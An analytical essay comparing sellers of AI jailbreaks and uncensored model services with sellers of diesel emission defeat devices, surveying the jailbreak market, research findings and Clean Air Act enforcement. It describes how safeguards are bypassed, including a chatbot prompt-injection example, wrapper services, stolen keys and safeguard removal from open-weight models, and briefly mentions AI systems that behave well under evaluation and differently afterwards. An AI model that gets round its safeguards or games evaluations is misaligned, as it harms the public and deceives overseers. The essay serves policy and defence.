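# Policing sellers of AI jailbreaks: lessons from emissions defeat-device enforcement

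## AI safeguards, jailbreaks and emissions defeat devices

Companies that offer AI systems to the public build in safeguards, which are measures that stop those systems from giving harmful help, such as working code for a cyberattack. A jailbreak is a technique for getting an AI system to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Some businesses and criminals sell jailbreaks, or access to AI models whose safeguards they have already bypassed. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has spent years pursuing an older trade that looks similar, the sale of parts and software that disable the pollution controls on vehicles, especially diesel pickup trucks. How much we can learn from the older trade about the newer one depends on how alike they are.

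### What safeguards do, and what a jailbreak is

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, uses "safeguard" to mean any technical measure or process for preventing harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts technical safeguards by when they operate. Some shape the model while the developer is building it, for instance by removing dangerous material from the training data. Others filter inputs and outputs while people use the model, and a third group traces AI-made content after it starts circulating.

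Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the layers of safeguards fit together in Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also analyses past use for patterns of misuse and runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block the model's answer when a request looks harmful. Classifiers can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones. Anthropic deliberately set these to err on the side of blocking, knowing that they would frustrate users by also stopping many requests that are probably innocent. Diesel owners have a very similar complaint.

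The term "jailbreak" comes from the iPhone, whose owners removed Apple's restrictions to run unauthorised apps, as TDWI's *What Is Jailbreaking?* (2026) explains. With a chatbot, the jailbreak is often just a piece of text. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts a harmless case in which Chris Bakke told a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then asked for a 2024 Tahoe on a budget of one dollar, and the chatbot accepted.

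Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that were unlikely to do harm, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, similarly defines a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works on many different requests, perhaps in unrelated fields. Paying customers presumably prefer universal jailbreaks, since a single purchase covers many uses.

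Defences have improved, though unevenly. CNAS reports that in January 2026 one of Anthropic's defences survived more than 1,700 hours of expert attack without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. In April the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, but developers can still patch weaknesses after they are found. When Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government responded on June 12 with export controls, and Anthropic took the model offline for everyone. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time.

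Patching works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the developer cannot monitor or repair the copies. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that removing the safeguards from such models once took time and deep expertise but has recently become far easier. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and found all of them vulnerable to tampering.

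### What emission controls do, and why owners remove them

"Tampering" is also the legal term for removing or disabling a truck's emission controls. A diesel engine produces nitrogen oxides (NOx) and fine soot, and an emission control is any part or software that the manufacturer installs to reduce them. EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) describes the usual controls. One system feeds part of the exhaust back through the engine so that less NOx forms. A filter traps soot. A catalyst, working with a liquid called diesel exhaust fluid, turns NOx into nitrogen and water. Software in the engine computer manages these systems, and a diagnostic system monitors the sensors and warns the driver when something needs repair. When all the controls work, a modern diesel pickup emits about 0.2 grams of NOx per mile, roughly a fiftieth of what was standard in the 1980s.

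This leaves owners with repair bills and lost time. SBA Office of Advocacy's *Diesel Emissions Rules Are Hammering Small Fleets and Builders* (2026) puts the price of a replacement soot filter at up to $3,500 before labour and a forced cleaning cycle at up to $1,000. One small dealer in Iowa told the office that about 75% of the three-quarter-ton pickups in the shop were there for emission-system trouble, at an average of $1,500 a visit. The office represents small businesses inside the federal government and wants the rules repealed or loosened, so its anecdotes are not a random sample. But they fit the first motive on EPA's list, avoiding the cost and time of maintenance.

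Pickup Truck Talk (2026), an enthusiast site, reports owners' claims of 80 to 150 extra horsepower and one to five more highway miles per gallon. These owners have already made the modification, so they may overstate its benefits.

Drivers also resent that when a truck's exhaust-fluid system develops a fault, the truck automatically limits its speed and power until someone fixes it. Lockridge (2026), in *DTNA Software Update Gives Truckers More Time Before DEF Derates Take Effect*, reports that Daimler Truck is updating about 330,000 vehicles to delay these slowdowns. In July 2026 EPA proposed to end them. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties* (2026), which seven other environmental groups co-signed, objects that this would encourage tampering and leave no backstop. The groups calculate that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, extra NOx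 emissions between 2027 and 2055 would reach 2.4 to 4.3 million tons. Ending the slowdowns could instead reduce tampering, because drivers would have one less reason to remove the whole system. Nobody has tested either prediction yet.

Removing a vehicle's emission controls usually requires a product that somebody sells. In the aftermarket, the trade in parts and software for vehicles already sold, a defeat device is a part or piece of software with a principal effect of disabling those controls. Tampering is the removal or disabling of the controls on a particular vehicle. The typical software product is a delete tune, which reprograms the engine computer so that the truck runs normally, with no warning light, after someone has cut the filter and catalyst out of the exhaust. In tests that EPA cites, trucks with every control removed or disabled emitted 30 to 300 times as much NOx as before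 and 15 to 40 times as much soot.

The number of such trucks is uncertain. EPA estimated that owners had removed the controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in the decade before 2020, about 15% of those originally certified with them. Sales records directly supported about 352,000 of these, and the agency extrapolated the rest. The count covers only products its investigators had found. In the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Report Overview with Seth Gerhart* (2023), the guest said that no one really knows how widespread the problem is, and relayed one enforcement official's guess that the true rate could be as high as 40% of all diesel trucks.

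### Volkswagen is the wrong precedent

Many readers will know the phrase "defeat device" from the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, which was a different kind of offence from selling defeat devices in the aftermarket. *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts that Volkswagen put software in 11 million vehicles that lowered emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. The manufacturer deceived the regulator without the buyers' knowledge. In the aftermarket, the manufacturer sells a truck that complies with the law, and an outside firm later sells a way to undo that compliance to an owner who knows what it does.

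The law also separates carmakers' defeat devices from aftermarket ones. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the US rule for manufacturers, which concerns devices that make emission controls less effective under ordinary driving conditions. A separate provision of the Clean Air Act covers aftermarket parts, and EPA's *Aftermarket Defeat Devices and Tampering are Illegal and Undermine Vehicle Emissions Controls* (2020) distinguishes the agency's campaign against those who make, sell or install aftermarket defeat devices from its cases against carmakers. The aftermarket drew less attention, though the problem was at least as large. A news report summarised in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Illegal Tampering by Diesel Pickup Owners Is Worsening Pollution* put the number of cheating Volkswagens in the United States at about half a million, close to the number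 of pickups stripped of emission controls, and noted that no single corporation was behind the pickups. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant* suggested that the tampering could do more harm within the United States than the Volkswagen affair.

Jailbreak selling resembles only the aftermarket trade in defeat devices. The comparison AI researchers have published is with Volkswagen, whose AI counterpart would be a developer, or a model, that behaves well under evaluation and differently afterwards. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, defines an AI defeat device by three elements: something that distinguishes a test from ordinary use, a concealed change of behaviour that depends on it, and a resulting performance gap that makes the system look better than it is. A jailbreak does not fit this definition, because the buyer wants the model to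 answer and has no evaluator to fool. Ferrara proposes borrowing from emissions enforcement, including tests that compare laboratory with real-world behaviour and strict liability for engineered devices, but those measures are aimed at makers. *Certified Safe* likewise uses Volkswagen as a warning about AI companies that might deceive a regulator.

No published work appears to compare jailbreak sellers with sellers of delete tunes, so the analogy still needs testing. The closest anyone seems to have come is a comment by the law firm Proskauer on a 2025 appeals court ruling about EZ Lynk, a company accused of distributing defeat devices. Proskauer thinks the court's reasoning could matter for generative AI, app stores and online marketplaces, but its point is about platforms rather than jailbreak sellers.

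### The four parties

Both trades involve the same four roles.

| Role | Diesel trucks | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Maker of the controlled product | Vehicle or engine manufacturer | AI developer |
| Seller of the bypass | Firms that write delete tunes, make removal hardware, resell either or install them | Jailbreak seller |
| User | Truck owner or fleet operator | Customer who wants the blocked help |
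| Platform | Online marketplace, or software service that delivers the tunes | Marketplace, messaging channel or site that hosts models |

The comparison is weakest for the maker of the product. A truck manufacturer has little control over a vehicle once it is sold, whereas an AI developer that runs its own model handles every request and can change the safeguards quickly. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position as the truck manufacturer.

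EPA found that defeat devices reach buyers through a chain of businesses. It identified 32 makers of delete tunes, with 57 product lines between them, and distributors often sold to other distributors before a product reached the final buyer. Users include companies as well as hobbyists. In one criminal case that EPA describes, six men connected with a Pennsylvania hauling company faced charges over defeat devices on about thirty of its heavy trucks, which the company had recorded in its books as exhaust systems. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* also lists a 2023 federal complaint against the online marketplace eBay.

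### Why the comparison appeals, and where it strains

A truck's emission controls mostly protect people outside it. The pollution they prevent is linked to asthma, heart attacks and early death among people who breathe the air nearby, so the owner's consent does little to justify removing them. AI safeguards against cyberattacks or fraud also mainly protect other people. The buyer of a jailbreak bears hardly any of the risk, which falls on people who had no say in the sale, such as those who later receive scam emails. The best reason to take the analogy seriously is that sellers in both trades profit by removing protections that exist for other people's benefit.

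Unlike a truck without its emissions controls, which pollutes on every mile whatever the driver intends, a jailbroken model does damage only if someone asks it for something damaging and then acts on the answer. Sometimes the bypass unlocks nothing of consequence. Anthropic examined the Amazon researchers' bypass of Fable 5, for example, and found that many weaker models could identify the same software flaws without a bypass.

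Jailbreaks are also harder to measure than excess emissions. The law limits a truck's emissions, and a laboratory can measure in grams per mile how far a modified truck exceeds those limits. AI developers in the United States have largely chosen their own safeguards, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds limited evidence on how well these work across real uses. Anthropic concedes that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The company has proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works for, how easily an attacker can use it and how easily people can find it. Such scores would be a start, but courts could not yet make much use of them.

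Text jailbreaks are also easier to copy than delete tunes. Makers of delete tunes generally lock each one to a single vehicle, and the buyer must typically supply the vehicle's identification number to unlock it. EPA relied on this when it counted one truck for every tune sold. A text jailbreak has no such lock, so any buyer can post it on a forum, and shutting down the seller does not remove those copies. A shutdown is more effective against a seller who keeps the bypass on a server and charges by the month, because customers lose access when the service closes.

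Sellers may also be harder to reach. A jailbreak seller needs no workshop or warehouse and can trade under a pseudonym from another country, as many probably do. EPA says parts of the truck trade also operate secretively and keep their real business out of their records. Still, the agency based its 2020 estimate on the sales records of 26 companies and gathered its evidence through site inspections, formal information requests and interviews. Those methods don't work against a seller known only by a username until a platform or payment company reveals who the seller is.

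## What jailbreak sellers offer, what it costs and whether it works

People sell different things as ways around AI safeguards, and who could stop a seller depends on the product. Some sell text for the buyer to paste into an ordinary chatbot. Others run a wrapper service, which is a paid chatbot that passes customers' requests to another company's model with a bypass added. Resellers trade in accounts and API keys, the codes that let outside software use a developer's model and identify whom to bill. Some firms rent out open-weight models with the safeguards removed, though anyone can download similar models for free. Other sellers take the money and deliver nothing.

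| Product | Usual supplier | What it depends on | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and templates | Pseudonymous sellers on forums and Telegram | A weakness the developer has not yet fixed | The developer, by patching |
| Wrapper service | A small operator with a website or Telegram bot | A developer's model, a web host, a payment company | The developer, by closing the account; the host or payment company, less completely |
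| Resold or stolen access | Resellers and account thieves | Accounts or keys that still work | The developer, or the account's real owner |
| Open-weight model without safeguards | Volunteers who publish models; firms that host them | Servers and payments, if a firm hosts the model | The host or payment company; nobody, once people have copies |
| Fake | Fraudsters | Buyers who cannot check or complain | The forum or payment company |

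### The first systematic study

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to measure the trade systematically. Its title is the researchers' word for a malicious service that runs on a large language model. They searched nine underground markets and forums for AI-related listings posted between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the 13,353 listings they collected advertised such a service, and these covered 14 services. The researchers bought seven of the services and got free trial copies of two more. They also tested 198 chatbots from two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT, which brought the sample to 207. The study's totals therefore mostly describe free public projects, not services sold underground.

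Almost no sellers seemed to have their own model. The researchers identified eight underlying models, six of them commercial products of OpenAI or Anthropic. Of the 198 public projects, 174 used OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Two of the paid services, WolfGPT and Evil-GPT, passed requests without a jailbreak to older OpenAI models that would answer almost anything. Both services, and a third called DarkGPT, stopped working when OpenAI retired those models in January 2024.

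The products worked unevenly. When the researchers asked the paid services for malicious programs, the share of answers with code that would compile ranged from 5% for the worst service to 67% for the best. Code that compiles may still do no damage. The researchers ran 22 programs that the services had written to exploit two known flaws in a particular piece of software, and none succeeded. They then tried those 22, plus 17 written for a third flaw, against practice software designed to be easy to attack, and seven of the 39 worked. Survey participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of older phishing emails written without AI. A higher price did not bring better results. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse on every task than Evil-GPT, which cost $10. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so these scores are a poor guide to what a buyer would get today.

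Lin and colleagues also traced one seller's income. WormGPT, the most notorious service of 2023, charged €109 a month, and its two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 in 84 payments between July 20 and September 12 of that year. The 27 Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000 each and made up nearly all of the total, so a few large purchases probably brought in more than monthly subscriptions did. The researchers paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other customers reported the same problem, so some of the income may well have come from defrauding buyers.

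Three years later the market is larger but has much the same structure. *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026*, a survey that the security company Rapid7 published in June 2026, found that most sellers still repackage other people's models. Rapid7 thinks the demand is real but describes the market as volatile and full of hype.

### Prompts and templates

The simplest product is a piece of text. Group-IB, another security company, counted 251 jailbreak posts on dark-web forums by the end of September 2025, nearly twice as many as in all of 2024. The count includes requests from would-be buyers as well as offers, so it is a better measure of interest than of sales.

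Group-IB's main example is BRUTUS, which a vendor advertised on Exploit, a Russian-language forum. Subscribers get reusable templates for several mainstream models, and Group-IB puts the price of such packages at $50 to $200 a month. The templates keep breaking, so a subscription suits them. In one case Group-IB describes, a template went on sale in October, defenders had added it to public detection rules by December, and the vendor released a new version within weeks. Makers of delete tunes have less trouble with their products breaking.

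Much of the trade in prompts looks cheaper and less organised than BRUTUS. ZeroFox's June 2026 *Flash Report* quotes a forum user who said Telegram channels and bots were selling jailbreak prompts at low prices. ZeroFox also found a Telegram account whose owner claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly every major model but listed no prices. Another actor claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 within a day of its release, and gave away the complete file. Nobody has shown that these prompts worked.

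Lin and colleagues found that publicly available jailbreaks could produce output very similar to that of the paid services. These free alternatives presumably keep prices down.

### Wrapper services

A wrapper service handles the jailbreak for the customer. *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Ciancaglini and Sancho's review for the security company Trend Micro, found that selling jailbroken access to commercial models was still the dominant business at the end of 2025, and found no real home-grown criminal models. Training a competitive model takes enormous resources, whereas an account with an AI developer is cheap.

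One of their cases is Xanthorox, which costs $300 a month. Its seller claims to run an uncensored model on private servers, but their analysis suggests it uses a mainstream model, probably Google's Gemini. Trend Micro's *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox* reports that the seller publicly forbids criminal use and describes the product as a tool for ethical hacking. Such a disclaimer is easy to make and could complicate a legal case that depends on proving the seller's intent.

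Kriminal.ai sells more openly. Anyone can find its site through Google, according to *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* by ThreatDown, the business arm of the security firm Malwarebytes. The site has a login button, a cryptocurrency checkout and five tiers. The lowest is free, paid plans start at $12.99 a month and the top one costs $99. The seller advertises on a cybercrime network that the product is not just a jailbreak of someone else's model. But ThreatDown found that the site's code names Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the main engine, and when asked, the chatbot identified itself as Grok 4. The code also lists Anthropic's Claude for long documents, but SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) points out that this link rests on the code alone, which does not show how the seller obtained access.

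ThreatDown argues that Kriminal.ai is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only its own part of the business. Cloudflare sees web traffic and the payment company sees a payment, so closing the service would take about a dozen separate complaints. This probably overstates the difficulty. xAI receives the requests to Grok with the bypass attached, so it can see much more than the others. If xAI closed the account, the operators would need a new one, or a different model, to get their main product working again. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's terms ban both jailbreaking and reselling its output. As of August 2026, neither xAI nor Anthropic had said whether it had acted.

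Jailbreakers can move quickly from giving jailbreaks away to selling them. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports research by the security firm Cato Networks on an actor called Trim, who posted a free jailbreak tutorial on a Russian-language forum on March 31, 2026. By June 21, Trim was advertising a tool that scans websites for security weaknesses using jailbroken Claude and another model. Trim reported paying a Telegram reseller $4 for the Claude key. Trim offered the first 50 testers free access, and there is no evidence yet that anyone has paid.

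Prices for wrapper services are hard to compare. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* reported in 2025 that sellers of WormGPT's successors and imitators typically charged €60 to €100 a month, or €550 a year, and that some offered a private installation for €5,000. In 2026 ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* described a WormGPT copy at $15 or $50 a month. Those prices are well below the original WormGPT's €109, but different people run these services, and Rapid7 found that the modern variants share no code with the original, so they may have little in common besides the name.

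### Resold and stolen access

Every wrapper service needs access to somebody's model, and a separate trade supplies it. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes newcomers to the forums who offered brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok and quickly attracted interest. Rapid7 also found stolen accounts for sale. Someone who buys a hijacked key can run up charges at the victim's expense, and a stolen company account may also contain source code, contracts or customer data. Microsoft brought a case against Storm-2139, a group that exploited stolen credentials in this way.

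Some buyers want accounts with fewer restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give vetted security professionals more freedom for legitimate work. ReliaQuest found a forum seller who advertised such accounts at $140 and raised the price in steps to $600, citing high demand. The same seller offered ordinary API keys at 80% below the official price. ReliaQuest could not fully verify the offers, though another forum user claimed to have paid $500 for an account.

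An ordinary resold account still has its safeguards, so its seller supplies something a jailbreak service can use, not the jailbreak itself. Resold accounts meant for defenders are harder to classify. They give criminals help that the developer meant to withhold but involve no technical bypass, so a law that covered only such bypasses would miss them.

A law that covered all resale would apply to many people with no criminal purpose. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that resell access to AI models, including in countries where the developers do not offer it. They found these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. The official terms forbid this resale, and a developer can stop it by revoking the access key. Finding the reseller is harder, because 15 of the 17 services were run by individuals who did not clearly identify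 themselves.

### Open-weight models without safeguards

A seller who uses an open-weight model does not need a developer's permission to stay in business. ThreatDown's *Cybercrime in the age of AI* (2026) counted 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, that their publishers had labelled "uncensored" or something similar. Publishers added 75 such models in July 2025 and 611 in June 2026. Together, the models had more than 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because one person or automated system can download many copies. Plenty of people also want an unrestricted model for fiction or research.

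These downloads are free, whereas GhostGPT, a chatbot sold over Telegram, costs $50 a week. ReliaQuest found that forum users increasingly prefer uncensored open-weight models, even though they are less capable than the best commercial ones. Users can run open-weight models privately, and no developer can suddenly withdraw them. Paying customers mainly get convenience, since they would need expensive hardware to run the larger models themselves.

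Luciferus is an uncensored AI service marketed to criminals. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Sophos spotted the advert on the Exploit forum on August 24, 2026, with plans at $35, $55 and $75 a month. The service's website listed different plans, at $22 to about $47. The seller claims to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, which Sophos could not confirm. Sophos researchers think, with low confidence, that the product runs on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Using the cheapest plan, they asked for a simple piece of malware and received code, which they did not run. The test supports the seller's claim that Luciferus answers such requests, but doesn't show whether the answers are any good.

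Abliteration.ai sells a similar service openly. It quotes about $5 per million tokens (word fragments, the usual billing unit for AI services) and promises not to keep customers' prompts by default (*abliterated-model*). It also offers open-weight models "without content restrictions" (*OpenAI-Compatible Uncensored LLM API*). *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that business customers can get audit logs and set their own rules. Alby markets another uncensored service, which charges by use, requires no account and says the law is the only limit on what customers may ask.

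Investigators could find a business like Abliteration.ai far more easily than a pseudonymous forum seller, but the business may not be breaking any law. A web host or payment company could stop either from operating for a while, but the underlying models would remain available and customers could learn to do without the seller. Mills also reports that in a May 2026 test by the *Financial Times* and the safety group Alice, freely available tools removed the safeguards from Google and Meta models in under ten minutes.

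### Fakes

Some buyers get nothing. The sellers of FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment from Lin and colleagues and never provided access, as WormGPT's seller had. Rapid7 describes many of the smaller brands on Telegram as "scam-of-the-month" services, though it acknowledges that some work. Sellers can change a service's name to escape a bad reputation as well as to evade a takedown.

Other products exist but differ from what is advertised. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 of the model connections offered by three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed a check of whether they provided the named model. On medical exam questions, a Gemini model that scored about 84% through Google scored about 37% through the resellers. Ciancaglini and Sancho found that DevilGPT, despite its name, mostly collected links to other AI tools. They are also sceptical of a site using the WormGPT name, whose operators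 claim to have raised over $3 million from 147 investors.

A criminal cheated by a seller can hardly sue, but some forums run their own arbitration. Sophos found complaints there about the seller of one AI hacking tool, all apparently resolved. A fake jailbreak is less dangerous to the public than a real one, but it is still included when a security company counts listings.

### Buyers, revenue and harm

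Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection against the threat they describe. Group-IB's page on jailbreaks promotes its own testing service, and ThreatDown told readers in July 2026 that they had six months to prepare. Their close examinations of individual products deserve more trust than their counts of posts. Flashpoint and Group-IB counted different kinds of posts, and neither counted sales. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* recorded over 22 million illicit posts discussing or advertising AI in the first half of 2026, while Group-IB found 251 posts offering or seeking jailbreaks in most of 2025.

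Adverts can also stay online after the products stop working. By March 2024, 24 of the 25 listings that Lin and colleagues had found were still online, but only four of the nine services they had obtained still worked.

Little is known about the buyers. A Cato Networks researcher told CyberScoop that people paying hundreds or thousands of euros were probably after profit, which is a reasonable guess. Group-IB found that criminal chatbots had more than 1,000 users in total, at prices of $30 to $200 a month, but it gives no upper limit. Every 1,000 paying users would bring the sellers $30,000 to $200,000 a month, so even with several times as many users, the business would be tiny compared with the legitimate AI industry. Kriminal.ai claims on its dashboard to have more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Even if both numbers are true, that is about eight messages per user, and all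 the messages together would have cost $1,840 at the advertised ten cents each.

Lin and colleagues traced the income of WormGPT's seller, but nobody appears to have done this for any other seller. There is also no set of sales records for jailbreaks like the one EPA had for delete tunes.

There is also little evidence of harm. Lin and colleagues looked for the output of the paid services in public collections of malware and phishing and found no match, though they could search only a small part of what criminals produce. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* quotes experts who think AI mainly increases the volume of familiar scams. That would still hurt many people, but much of the harm could happen without a jailbreak seller.

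Academic researchers, who have no security products to sell, report more modest effects. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They concluded that other accounts overstate how much jailbroken models help people learn to hack, and that criminals who use AI mostly choose mainstream products. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. AI had its largest effects in areas that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots and search-engine fraud. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events at the stages where fraudsters carry out the crime and extract the money. Forum posts may understate AI use, since people can use it without mentioning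 it.

The sources disagree about how much safeguards help. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that safeguards limit new forms of harm. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro you've got this* analyses prompt logs that criminals left behind. It found that most of these criminals got mainstream models to comply without sophisticated bypasses, and that what they achieved depended largely on their own skill. Both findings could be right, because people who gave up after a refusal would leave few logs to find.

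If the logs are typical, though, many criminals don't need to buy a jailbreak, and shutting down the sellers would prevent only a small part of the harm. The case for pursuing sellers is stronger where safeguards are hard to bypass without help. Even there, some customers would switch to free open-weight models. ReliaQuest thinks that would still help defenders, because those models are generally less capable than the ones criminals would otherwise use.

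## What the Clean Air Act forbids sellers and users to do

Section 203(a)(3) of the Clean Air Act prohibits both an owner from stripping the emission controls from a truck and a business from selling the means to do it. Subparagraph (A) bans tampering, and subparagraph (B) bans making, selling and installing defeat devices. The government has to prove different things under each subparagraph.

Congress took twenty years to cover both sellers and users. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42* show that in 1970 it banned carmakers and dealers from knowingly removing emissions controls after a vehicle's sale. It added repair businesses and fleet operators in 1977. In 1990, it extended the tampering ban to everyone and outlawed parts that defeat the controls. Until then, private owners could remove the catalytic converters from their own cars without violating this provision.

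### Tampering

Before a vehicle reaches its first buyer, the tampering ban applies to anyone, regardless of what they knew. After that, the government must show that the person acted knowingly. In the Act's text, "knowingly" describes the removal, so an owner who knew the filter was being removed probably can't use ignorance of the Act as a defense.

Congress also banned "causing" any of these acts, so an owner who pays a shop to cut out the filter may be liable along with the shop. But the paragraph doesn't forbid driving a truck that somebody else has modified, so it doesn't cover a person who buys a pickup second-hand with the filter already removed and drives it. EPA notes that some states do ban people from driving, selling or registering a tampered vehicle. An AI law modelled on the federal ban would not cover people who only use a model that someone else has jailbroken, including most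 customers of a wrapper service.

### Defeat devices

The defeat-device ban covers making, selling, offering to sell and installing a part, but not buying one. Because installing is covered, an owner who loads a delete tune at home appears to violate both this ban and the tampering ban.

The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, interpreted the remaining terms in *United States v. EZ Lynk* (2025), a case about a product for reprogramming vehicles. The judges had to accept the government's allegations as true at that stage, so their conclusions about the company may not hold up at trial, but their reading of the Act is more likely to last.

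The product must be a "part or component" intended for use with a motor vehicle. The company argued that its system was only an accessory, like a phone plugged into the dashboard. The court replied that Congress had covered parts for use *with* a vehicle as well as parts *of* one, and that "for use with" would be pointless if every part had to belong to the vehicle. The system included a physical device that plugs into the truck, so the judges did not have to decide whether software sold on its own is a part. EPA thinks it is. *EPA Tampering Policy* (Bodine, 2020), which explains whom the agency pursues and why, lists engine tunes among the products covered.

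Congress worded the test as "a principal effect" rather than "the main purpose", so a product can have several principal effects. Suppose a tune adds 100 horsepower and also switches off the soot filter. Its seller may say truthfully that most customers want the power, but disabling the filter is still one of the tune's main effects. The Second Circuit read "principal" to include effects that are merely considerable, as well as the most important ones.

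The other difference is that a part's effect does not depend on what the seller intended. In 1987 Julian Morris, a lobbyist for parts makers, told Congress that his members could not possibly judge whether tampering was a principal use of a part that also had lawful uses. He asked lawmakers to require proof that the seller intended the tampering, but they did not add that requirement.

Morris still had a point. The judges relied on allegations that many of the tunes available through the system were delete tunes, that hundreds of online posts described using it for deletion, and that the government had found more than 50 adverts for trucks whose emission controls had been deleted with it. The government did not allege what share of the posts on the company's own forum were about deletion. The court said reprogramming tools remain legal if defeating emission controls isn't one of their principal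 effects, but it gave no threshold, so the seller of a general-purpose tool still has to guess whether the tool is legal. Firms that sell software for testing AI models would have the same worry, since a tool that finds weaknesses can also exploit them.

Finally, the person must know, or should know, that someone is selling, installing or using the part to defeat emission controls. This standard is easier to prove than the actual knowledge that the tampering ban requires of an owner. It suits businesses because they deal with many customers and can see how those customers use a product. In the EZ Lynk case, support staff had allegedly helped customers whose trucks had their emission controls removed or disabled, and had clicked "love" on those customers' posts. The court treated those employees' knowledge as the company's and rejected the argument that junior employees don't count, so a company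 gains little by keeping its managers ignorant.

### The penalties

| | Tampering | Defeat devices |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Anyone who removes or disables a control, or causes this | Anyone who makes, sells, offers or installs a defeat device, or causes this |
| What the government must prove about the act or product | The control came off or stopped working | A principal effect of the part is to defeat a control |
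| What it must prove about the person | Knowing removal, once the first buyer has the vehicle | The person knew or should have known of the use |
| Maximum civil penalty | $5,911 per vehicle; $59,114 if a manufacturer or dealer did it | $5,911 per part |

The caps are $59,114 and $5,911 for penalties assessed on or after January 8, 2025, according to the eCFR's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. The penalty section of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* still lists the $25,000 and $2,500 that Congress set in 1990, but agencies raise those amounts for inflation. One EPA web page still shows $45,268 and $4,527, which were already below the amounts that applied in 2020. *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, from the White House budget office (OMB), told agencies to keep using the 2025 amounts because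 a government shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025.

The maximum penalty is the same for selling one defeat device as for an owner's tampering with one truck. Sellers face far larger totals only because they sell so many devices. A firm that sells 5,000 delete tunes risks up to $29.6 million if each tune counts as one violation. The total could be higher, because EPA says a single product that alters several emission controls involves multiple violations. The tenfold higher cap applies only to manufacturers and dealers. An independent repair shop that removes the emission controls from ten trucks faces the same cap per truck as an owner, for a total of up to $59,110, although the government could also count each defeat device the shop installed.

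Actual penalties can be much lower than the maximum. Courts and EPA must consider the seriousness of the violation, the violator's gain from it, the size of the business, its compliance record, any steps it took to correct the violation and whether the penalty would put it out of business. EPA can impose penalties without going to court, but normally only up to $472,901 per violator. Eighty defeat devices at the full rate would reach that limit, so for a large seller EPA generally has to go to court or get special permission from the Attorney General.

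### Why EPA goes after sellers

EPA could use the tampering ban against any owner who removes a filter, but according to Bodine, the agency concentrates on companies that make or sell defeat devices, companies that tamper with commercial fleets, and shops that routinely remove emission controls.

The number of trucks alone makes this choice almost unavoidable. In 2020 EPA said it had resolved more than seventy cases in five years. At that pace, separate cases against the owners of the 550,000 pickups in its estimate would take about 39,000 years. Each case would also achieve very little. *EPA updates aftermarket defeat device enforcement policy* (2020) puts the estimated extra NOx from all those trucks at just over half a million tons, or about one ton per truck.

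Evidence is easier to get from a seller, whose records may document thousands of sales, than from an owner. To build a case against an owner, investigators have to find the truck, inspect it and establish who removed the emissions controls, since a previous owner may have done it. A case against a seller can also prevent future removals. EPA has used settlements to make sellers hand over their computer code and stop supporting products already sold, which makes it harder for customers to keep those products working.

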